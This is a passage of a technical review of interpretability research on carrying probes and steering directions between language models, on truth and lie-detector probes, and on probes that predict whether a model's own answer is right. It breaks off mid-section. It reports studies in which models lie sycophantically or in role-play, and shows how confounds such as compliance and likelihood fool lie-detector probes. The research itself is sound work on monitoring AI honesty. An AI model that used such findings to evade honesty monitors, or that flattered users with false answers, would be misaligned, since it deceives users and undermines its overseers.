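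Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a small network to match one model to another. For each layer of one model, the network learnt how much weight to give every layer of the other. Across 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models, early layers mostly matched early layers and late layers matched late ones, but each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers in the other model. Restricting each layer to a single counterpart made the match worse.

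This may reflect the similarity of vectors in neighbouring layers, where averaging can reduce noise, rather than one layer's function being spread over several layers in the other model. Sudakov and colleagues moved activations into another model and applied that model's probe for wrong answers to trivia questions. The learnt match raised the AUROC by only 0.004 to 0.037 compared with matching by relative depth, depending on the models' relative sizes. Relative depth is a reasonable place to start, as long as the researcher also checks other layers.

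### Carrying a direction through a linear map

To move a probe or direction between models, a researcher first runs the same texts through both and records an activation from each, usually at the last token, since two models may split the same text into different tokens. A regression then finds the matrix M and offset b that best predict one model's activations from the other's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

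The texts need no labels. Most studies use ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large weights.

A steering direction and a probe need different treatment, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out. A steering direction δ is a movement from one activation to another. The offset cancels, so the direction in B is Mδ. A probe w turns an activation into a score. To score an activation from B, one has to translate it back into A with a reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c, which gives

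w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + a constant

so the carried probe is Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns swapped. Suppose B stores the same two numbers as A but doubles the first. The steering direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because the first number has to move twice as far. The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because the first number now counts double and needs half the weight. The two rules agree only if the map is a rotation.

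Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia to fit such maps from each of three chat models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, to each of the others. They then used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment, giving twelve cases in total. So that a direction would not seem more effective only because it was applied more strongly, they compared steering at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

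Probes carried from one model to another kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. The carried steering directions, which were differences of means, had 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases. Part of this gap arises because the probes' AUROC was close to 1, where even large differences in separation change AUROC only slightly. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept 65–79% and did better than the steering directions in 9 of the 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

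The maps may also account for some of the steering loss. They explained 48–70% of the variation in activations on neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Armstrong and colleagues found that the success of a transfer depends mostly on which texts the researcher used to fit the map.

The reason lies in the regression. If the sum of squared activations along one of the main axes of the training texts is s, ridge regression keeps only this share of a direction along that axis:

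s / (s + λ)

The share is close to 1 when the texts vary a lot along an axis and 0 when they do not vary along it at all, in which case the direction is lost in the transfer between models.

Armstrong and colleagues carried refusal directions, and also correctness directions, the difference of means between right and wrong answers. They measured

recovery = (effect of the carried direction − no direction) / (effect of the model's own direction − no direction)

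TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Texts behind the map | Refusal steering | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Correctness, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% | 15% | −66% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 77% | 16% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts for the task | 102% | 98% | 88% |

Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. Sixteen harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough to raise recovery for refusal from 54% to 102%. The low figure for ARC in the middle row shows that the coverage has to match the format of the text as well as its subject. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but without answers, and the correctness direction works on a question followed by a possible answer.

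Armstrong and colleagues take the refusal result as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models, but the 102% is weak support for this. A regression on harmful and harmless requests learns to predict the receiving model's average activation for each kind, as long as the source distinguishes them. It therefore maps the difference between the source's averages to the difference between the receiving model's averages, which is the receiving model's own refusal direction. Word counts would probably work as a source too, although they have no refusal mechanism to share with Llama. The 54% is better evidence, because the ordinary questions did not contrast harmful with harmless requests. The correctness results are also better evidence than the 102%, because nothing in the unlabelled prompts marks which answer is right.

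Other attempts at transfer have been less successful. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Syed transferred a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The direction changed the models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Agarwal (2026) transferred steering directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the transferred directions had an effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the models' own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage of the transferred directions was not statistically significant.

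Transfer within a family is an easier test because the models usually share a tokenizer and much of their training. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that directions for the language of a reply carry over between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that directions from 1B and 3B models in the Llama 3 family successfully steered Llama 3 8B. The map used to transfer them was fitted only on the vectors that the models use to score output tokens.

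### Do models converge on the same representations?

If directions carry over between models, it may be because good models end up representing the world in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, even between text models and image models.

Murphy and Brostow offer some of the broadest support among language models. For each of 1,456 words, they computed the direction at a given layer that most raises a model's tendency to produce that word. They then compared the arrangement of these directions in 23 base models from five families using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that scores unrelated arrangements 0 and identical ones 1. In late layers, the average score across families was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the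 words. Much of this agreement comes from the output vocabulary, since the score was still 0.57 when they reset the layers to random values and kept only the trained output vectors.

A single rotation, fitted on 6,000 words, also mapped directions for 300 other words from one model to another. Steering with a direction has side effects. For example, steering towards "dog" can also raise "puppy". The side effects of the mapped directions correlated at 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own directions, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map not restricted to rotations.

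Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the usual similarity scores exaggerate how much models converge. With many dimensions and few texts, CKA is well above 0 even for unrelated models, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs, and deeper models have more, so the best score rises with depth by chance.

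Their correction is to shuffle which text goes with which in one of the models, repeat the whole analysis including the search over layers, and find the score τ that only 5% of shuffled runs exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

With a raw score of 0.40 and a τ of 0.30, only 0.14 is left.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models, the correlation with ability stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

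Murphy and Brostow's experiment does not settle what happens between two language models, and models can still be similar even if their similarity shows no trend with ability. The experiment also used a version of CKA that corrects for width, and compared layers at fixed depths. Either way, overall similarity is a poor guide to whether a particular signal can be carried from one model to another. The models that Armstrong and colleagues used had an average CKA of 0.84 at half depth, but a map fitted on one subject, such as school maths, usually predicted activations on other subjects less accurately than always guessing the average.

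### What counts as another architecture

Papers in this field use "architecture" loosely. Jeong, for example, counts Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 as two architectures. Nearly all the models studied are decoder-only transformers, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. They differ in width, depth, tokenizer and details of attention. Their training text also overlaps and comes largely from the web.

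Agreement among five model families does not amount to five independent confirmations, because the families may have learned the same patterns from similar training data. If fear and anger occur in similar contexts in every family's data, every competent model may place them close together. Murphy and Brostow tested a version of this by removing what word co-occurrence statistics could predict. The similarity fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, so simple word statistics are not the main cause, but subtler patterns in shared text could be.

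Armstrong and colleagues studied 110 ordered pairs of models, but the pairs are not independent because they come from only 11 models. Allowing for this made the uncertainty ranges two to three times wider.

Few researchers have looked for these signals outside transformers. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied standard methods to Mamba and RWKV, which use a running state instead of attention. They compared a Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset. Difference-of-means steering worked in both, though its effect was somewhat smaller in Mamba for many behaviours. In Mamba, it changed the probability of answers favouring the model's own survival by at most 0.15. The largest change in BTLM was 0.2, on a different behaviour. Steering towards refusal had little effect in either model.

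Paulo and colleagues also trained the two models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. In both Mamba and the transformer, probes trained on prompts with "Alice" still found the right answer in the "Bob" prompts. These experiments show that some methods do not depend on attention. However, they repeat the method in each model rather than transfer a direction from one to the other, and the shared training data could explain much of the agreement between the models.

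Later papers have other aims or less clear results. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) steers Mamba and related models to improve their scores on tests such as question answering. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tests a refusal direction from LLaDA in an ordinary Llama 3 model. LLaDA fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares three decoder-only models with FLAN-T5, a transformer with separate parts for reading and writing. Among the three decoder-only pairs, a learnt map picked out the right activation from a held-out set 45–50% of the time. The paper concludes that passing activations from one model to another during generation depends on the architecture.

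## Do models carry a general signal for whether a statement is true?

A linear probe can separate "The city of Paris is in France" from "The city of Paris is in Australia" using only a model's activations. It is much less clear whether the direction the probe finds also separates true sums from false ones, or an honest reply from one the model gives to please a user. A lie detector would have to do all of this, because lies can be about any subject.

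In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and Marks and Tegmark found that linear probes trained on one topic often worked on others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes the work that followed. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. Bürger and colleagues (2024) then proposed that models use two directions, one that marks truth in every statement and another that reverses when the statement contains "not".

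Wording alone explains little of the early success. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers that use only the words. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the word classifier was right on 50% of negated Spanish translations, which is chance, while the published probes for Llama 2 were right on 96% (13B) and 99% (70B). The probes transferred less well from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements. The word classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learnt which numbers come first in a true statement. The 13B probe was right on only 7%, so it may have learnt much the same thing. The 70B probe was right on 55%.

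### Negation, depth and difficulty

Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four chat models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for plain statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4. But up to layer 10 it had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so it ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. A signal for whether the city and the country belong together would give this result. By the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of statement.

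The relative importance of the two directions that Bürger and colleagues proposed also changed with depth. At layer 7, the direction that reverses when a statement is negated accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer they studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. The pair may therefore be an intermediate stage in the computation rather than the model's final representation of truth.

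The signal weakened when judging a statement took several steps. At layer 25, a probe trained on claims about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") scored 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, while a probe trained on five-city claims scored 0.82. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could judge these claims when asked. If a model can't work out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) in one pass, its activations won't contain a judgment about whether a stated answer is correct for a probe to detect.

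When the instruction "Is the following correct?" came before the statement, the probe directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those for the bare statements. The instruction also helped some probes transfer. Probes trained on two-operation sums worked poorly on bare factual statements but averaged 0.96 with the instruction added.

### Transfer between tasks

The strongest challenge to a single truth direction came from Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi 4 Mini answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. A language model marked the answers, and they trained a logistic regression to predict the marks from the activation at the end of each answer. The marks record whether the model answered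 correctly. This differs from whether a given statement is true, but many papers treat both as one "geometry of truth".

Probes trained on one of three general factual datasets (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA) also worked on the other two. Probes trained on biology or mathematics questions mostly worked only on their own subject. In Qwen, the cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5, though it was above 0.7 between the TriviaQA and NQ probes. Pairs with higher cosine similarity tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only a few of the 3,584 numbers in each activation. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used.

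A cosine of 0.4 is a partial overlap, so "orthogonal" overstates the result. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. But the probes still transferred poorly. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. No weighted sum of probes trained separately on the six datasets closed the gap either.

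A single probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as the seven specialised ones, but Azizian and colleagues got about the same result by adding the seven probes together. Such a sum can work even without a shared truth direction. Suppose a model marks truth in the first number of its activations for history questions and in the second for mathematics, with the other number at zero. A probe with weights (1, 1) then works on both subjects. A probe that succeeds on every dataset in its training mixture could therefore be detecting either one general signal or several separate ones.

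*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also found that training on several datasets, rather than on TruthfulQA alone, raised the AUROC on two other question sets by 31 and 28 percentage points in Qwen2 7B, and by 42 and 33 in Mistral 7B. The older GPT-2 base models gained at most 5.2 points. They differ from the others in both size and training, so it is unclear which difference explains the smaller gain.

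### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a model has some directions that mark truth in nearly every domain, some that mark it in only one, and many in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so it can fail on others even if the model has a general direction.

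They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the model judges whether a described action is wrong

The first four sets have about 1,200 claims each, half of them false, and the ethical set has 4,000 examples. Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, generated the claims in the first four. It made the false ones by negation, by changing a quantity or by substituting a wrong detail, so that they could not be identified just by the word "not". The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, and averaged its activations over the tokens of each claim.

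A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two other datasets, one of sycophantic lying and one of what Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying.

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions. They then asked again, adding an invented biography that presented the user as an expert who favoured one option. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time. The researchers paired each switch with a case in which the same expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone does not show which answer is a lie.

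When the original answer was correct, the switched answer is false, and a general truth direction should detect it. The probes scored just as poorly when the data included only these cases. Sycophancy may not be the only reason, because a multiple-choice science question is also harder than a claim about triangles, and Poulis and colleagues found that difficulty alone can make a truth probe fail. Testing the probes on the same questions without the expert would separate the effects of sycophancy and difficulty.

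In the expectation-inverted data, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and was followed by true or false statements. Ying and colleagues labelled the true statements as lies because they were not what the user had asked for. With these labels, a probe for literal truth would score near 0 and a probe for following the instruction would score near 1, so a score of 0.55 fits neither.

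A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But this direction cannot represent literal truth alone, because the expectation-inverted labels are the opposite of literal truth. It may represent something broader, such as honesty towards the user, or it may combine separate signals, as the (1, 1) probe does.

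### Comparing probes by their scores

Ordinary cosine similarity was a poor guide to which probes would transfer. Ying and colleagues replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

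Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first dimension of the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or 0.998. The probes' weights differ only on the second dimension, which hardly varies, so the probes give almost the same scores. Real activations are similarly lopsided. Those in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions, but most of their variation lies in fewer than 100.

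Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Much of this relationship follows from the weighted cosine's formula, though Ying and colleagues say it still needs a theoretical account. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. One of those probes was trained on texts of that kind and separates the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must also separate them well.

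The measure is therefore a good way to compare probes, and a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the low cosines that Azizian and colleagues reported. It doesn't explain why probes trained on different domains disagree.

### What chat training changes

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models, using probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth together and tested on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.62 for the 70B chat version and 0.59 for the 8B one. The probes also did worse on the chat version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

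In Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, the directions for sycophancy and for other kinds of truth moved apart only when Ying and colleagues penalized the probe's weights much more strongly, so the result is less secure outside Llama. They suggest that the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The experiment shows a correlation between the two, but it would take an intervention to show that one causes the other.

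### Why the general direction steers worse

Ying and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction, to separate general from specific directions. They started with probes trained on all domains, and the first direction they found classified every domain with at least 85% accuracy. After removing the directions shared by all or several domains, they trained new probes on one domain at a time. Most of these still did well on their own domain but were close to chance on the others.

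They then steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the change in log P(correct) − log P(wrong). Most of the domain-specific directions helped, with an average change of +0.05, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction produced a change of −0.07 because it raised the probability of the wrong answer more than that of the correct one.

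One likely reason is that the test questions were factual. Directions from factual domains suited them, while the general direction also included whatever separates sycophantic replies from honest ones. A direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. In the (1, 1) example, pushing along the probe's direction on a history question also changes the number used for mathematics, which at best wastes part of the push.

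These effects are small and come from one model at one steering strength. They were weakest where the model initially favoured the wrong answer, so steering mostly strengthened answers that were already right. Without random directions of the same length for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the 5 to 7% effect, if any, depends on which direction was used.

### Role-play and three confounds

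von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested truth probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts. Their 15 characters include a flat-earther, a wizard from Harry Potter and a medieval physician. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered 1,486 questions, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, which gave 8,916 replies. A reply counted as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if it suited the character.

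In this form, the prompt gives the answer away, because every false reply follows a character prompt and every true one follows "You are a helpful assistant". von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version in which they placed both replies after the same character prompt. Three more datasets set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** A long game awards points for false answers, until the model is more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
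- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt leaves her free to say so or not.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct reply to 7 + 6 is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong one is "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for four of the nine earlier probes and for a new one.

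| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Answers to the follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
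| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All nine earlier probes failed at least one test. On the compliance test, eight scored below 0.4, so they mostly ranked a wrong answer that followed instructions above a right answer that didn't. The ninth scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on persona belief. High scores on the likelihood test deserve some caution because its prompts state the correct answer before the model replies, so a probe could pass by checking whether the reply matches that answer.

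The new probe is trained on simple facts, as the earlier truth probes were, but some of its training prompts order the model to answer "No" when the right answer is "Yes", or the other way round. The labels still follow the facts, so truth is no longer tied to obedience or likelihood in the training data. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the probe's perfect scores on the obedience and likelihood tests unsurprising. Its results on the characters are better evidence because its training data included no role-play. It averaged at least 0.900 in all three models and both versions, although it fell to 0.693 for the wizard in Gemma 3 when both replies followed the character prompt.

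The compliance failure was less uniform in Gemma. The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 in Llama but 0.989 in Gemma 3 and 0.355 in Gemma 4. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confound tests but only 0.171 on the characters when both replies followed the same prompt. So the three confounds cannot explain every failure. The same training data can also produce probes that track different things in different models.

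### Which results repeat, and what the probes track

Linear probes can separate true from false simple factual claims in models from several families, and this is the best-replicated finding. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98 in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The gap between reading and steering also appeared for truthfulness in all three families, where steering along the best probe's direction changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as steering along the difference of means.

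Transfer has also failed in several model families, though the studies used different tests. Azizian and colleagues found failures between question sets in Qwen, Phi and Llama. Poulis and colleagues found them between easy and hard statements in Llama and Gemma, and von Klinski and colleagues found them under role-play in the same two families. The evidence that steering along a general direction has a weaker effect comes only from Llama 3.1 8B.

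Most of these probes seem to track a blend of literal truth and what a good reply would be in context. In ordinary text, the reply that is expected, obedient and likely from a well-trained assistant is usually also true. If the training set never separates the two, a probe can learn to use either, which would explain the scores near 0 on the compliance test and the 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying. The probe trained on forced wrong answers comes closest to literal truth, at least for facts that the models state correctly when nothing pushes them to do otherwise. von Klinski and colleagues did not test it on sycophantic replies, where the earlier truth probes did little better than chance.

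## Can a model's internal state predict whether its own answer will be right?

If a model's activations showed that its next answer was likely to be wrong, a program could warn the user or look the answer up instead. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that many researchers have trained probes to detect this, often with accuracies of 80–90%. These probes predict whether the model's own answer will be right, not whether a given statement is true.

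High accuracy is weak evidence that a probe detects anything about the answer. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones right and 20% of the hard ones. A probe that detects only difficulty could predict a right answer for every easy question and a wrong one for every hard question. Its predictions would be correct for 90% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, or 85% overall. A person could do as well by reading the questions, without any access to the model.

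### ConfabQA

A probe can use dates as a similar shortcut. Researchers who want questions a model can't answer often ask about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. If the other test questions are easy ones about older facts, the probe can predict wrong answers just by detecting a recent year.

Kazei built a test called ConfabQA to break this link. The name comes from confabulation, a fluent and confident answer that is wrong. Its 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known older facts, 153 about obscure older facts and 488 about events after the cutoff. An obscure question might be who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony. The answer was probably in the training data, but a small model is likely to get it wrong. Qwen3-1.7B got 62% of the well-known questions right, 33% of the obscure ones and 19%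 of the recent ones. Both right and wrong answers are therefore common among the older questions, and the cutoff cannot explain the difference.

The probe reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any of its answer. Kazei compared its accuracy with that of four text-only baselines, which used:

- the words and word pairs in the question
- simple measurements, such as its length, the year it mentions and the number of capitalised words
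- the same measurements plus the subject area
- all of these plus the category (well known, obscure or recent)

The last baseline is generous to the rival explanation, since it includes a person's estimate of how hard each question is. Kazei then subtracted the accuracy of the best baseline from that of the probe. For example, Qwen refused to answer 147 questions and got 402 wrong. The probe predicted which of the two would happen with 89.4% accuracy, and the best baseline, the one using words, reached 82.0%:

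89.4 − 82.0 = 7.4 percentage points

Always predicting that the model's answer would be wrong would have scored 73.2%. Without the text baselines, Kazei could have reported a 16.2-point lead over that score, even though more than half of the lead could be achieved using only the wording of the questions.

### Correctness beyond the question

The table gives these margins in percentage points for three small chat models. PopQA asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and TriviaQA is a set of quiz questions. Kazei sampled 800 questions from each and balanced the two classes, so that guessing would score 50%.

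| What the probe predicts | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, ConfabQA | +2.4 | +1.7 | +2.4 |
| Right answer, PopQA | +4.4 | – | +24.9 |
| Right answer, TriviaQA | +9.6 | – | +21.3 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, ConfabQA | +7.4 | +16.3 | +2.2 |
| Refusal or any other reply, PopQA | +10.2 | – | +18.4 |
| Refusal or any other reply, TriviaQA | +16.0 | – | +25.4 |

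On ConfabQA, Qwen's activations improved on text-based predictions of correctness by at most about 3 points. The margin was +3.0 for older questions and −2.5 for obscure ones. Part of the 3-point lead comes from choosing the best of 29 layers. When Kazei shuffled the labels and repeated the search, the margin averaged 0.6 points and exceeded 1.3 in 5% of the shuffles.

Llama's results on PopQA and TriviaQA are very different. Its size does not explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. Testing this explanation would require training the same model with and without that stage.

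Refusals account for only a small part of Llama's margin. Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions and 31% of the TriviaQA questions, and a refusal counts as not correct, so the probe could have scored well by predicting refusals. Without the refused questions, the margins were still 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA.

The probe may still be detecting how hard the question is. A small model's ability to name someone's occupation depends largely on how famous the person is, and word counts provide little information about the fame of a name that appears once in the data. None of the four baselines included a measure of popularity, so a probe that detected only whether Llama recognised the name could outperform them all. The activations in Galeone and colleagues' experiment similarly separated famous things from obscure ones. Such a signal in the model would be real and useful, but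 it would concern the question rather than the answer.

Kazei also trained a correctness probe on each of the three datasets and tested it on the other two. Llama's probes beat always guessing the most common label by an average of 18.9 points on their own dataset and 15.2 on the others, keeping about 81% of their lead. The equivalent figures were −14% for Qwen and −54% for Gemma, because both models' probes did worse than that baseline on new datasets. Among these models, only Llama's correctness signal transferred across datasets.

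The 81% is weaker evidence than it seems because it is a share of the lead over guessing, not over the text baselines, and because this test included the refusals. Llama refused about 500 of the 784 ConfabQA questions and got only about 44 wrong. A probe that detected only upcoming refusals would therefore be right about Llama's answers on 94% of ConfabQA. The probes trained on PopQA and TriviaQA scored 94.0% and 93.8% there.

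### Refusing or making something up

Probes predicted refusals better than text baselines did in both Qwen and Gemma. Qwen refused only questions about events after the cutoff, so Kazei repeated the test on those questions alone, where a recent date could not separate refusals from wrong answers. Qwen's margin rose to 9.6 points. Llama's margin of 2.2 points was within the variation between test splits, but it had little room to be larger because Llama refused about 92% of the questions it failed and the best text baseline already reached 93.6%. On PopQA and TriviaQA, where the classes were balanced, Llama had larger margins than Qwen, whose results on those datasets rest on only 39 and 28 refusals.

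In Qwen, the probe mostly detects the first word of the reply. Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff", so a signal that predicts them is unsurprising. The probe worked best at the last layer, one step before the model chooses its first word, and the tokens its direction promoted most were all versions of "as".

Steering experiments led to the same conclusion. Kazei steered the last activation before the reply towards refusal on 30 questions that Qwen had got wrong. When the added vector was nearly as long as the activation itself, 97% of the replies opened like refusals, but only 30% were refusals. The others went on to give an answer, as in "As of 2024, the film was directed by...". Forcing the reply to start with "As", without changing the activations, produced refusals 37% of the time. Steering with an SAE feature or with a direction optimised to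 produce refusal openings gave about the same refusal rate, although the three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart.

Pushing the other way turned as many as 77% of Qwen's refusals into wrong answers, while at least 93% of the right answers stayed right. So there was little knowledge behind the refusals. Kazei also steered along the direction for correctness, but pushing either way changed only a few borderline answers.

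In Gemma, pushes shorter than the activation turned 30–40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–20% for two random directions. The Llama experiment had only 12 wrong answers and used pushes up to eight times the length of the activation, so it provides little evidence about whether the direction of the push matters. No one has tested whether any of these directions is also involved in refusing harmful requests, which the next section covers.

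Kazei is the study's only author, and nobody has yet repeated it. Qwen3-1.7B itself labelled the answers on ConfabQA, including those from Gemma and Llama. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model with web search, agreed with 87% of its labels for Qwen's answers and was stricter. With Gemini's labels, the probe's lead over the word baseline fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 for correctness. The correctness lead became the larger of the two, so the claim that Qwen has a clear refusal signal and hardly any correctness signal depends partly on which model labels the answers. An automated check of 400 recent questions also flagged 22 with a wrong answer key or a false premise, and 107 were about facts from before the stated cutoff.

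### The model's own verdict

A probe that beats every text baseline may be detecting the model's judgement of its answer instead of whether the answer is right. The two usually agree, so ordinary test data can't show which one the probe detects. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked for cases where they disagree.

Four chat models from three families (Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B) answered each question eight times. The questions were maths problems or requests for the names of film actors. For each question with mixed results, Lu took one right and one wrong answer and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept only the pairs in which both verdicts were confident, meaning that the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 70% or at most 30%. Lu took the activations from the end of each answer, before the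 follow-up question.

This gives four groups of answers, whose average activations can be called A to D:

| | Model says it is right | Model says it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

A correctness signal should be stronger for right answers that the model rejected (B) than for wrong answers that it endorsed (C), and a signal for the model's verdict should show the reverse. Lu first computed the difference of means between right and wrong answers on one subject and tested this direction on the other. In all eight tests, the direction tended to score C above B, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87. It followed the model's verdict even though Lu had not used the verdicts to find it.

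Lu then used the four groups to estimate a separate direction for each:

verdict direction = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

correctness direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

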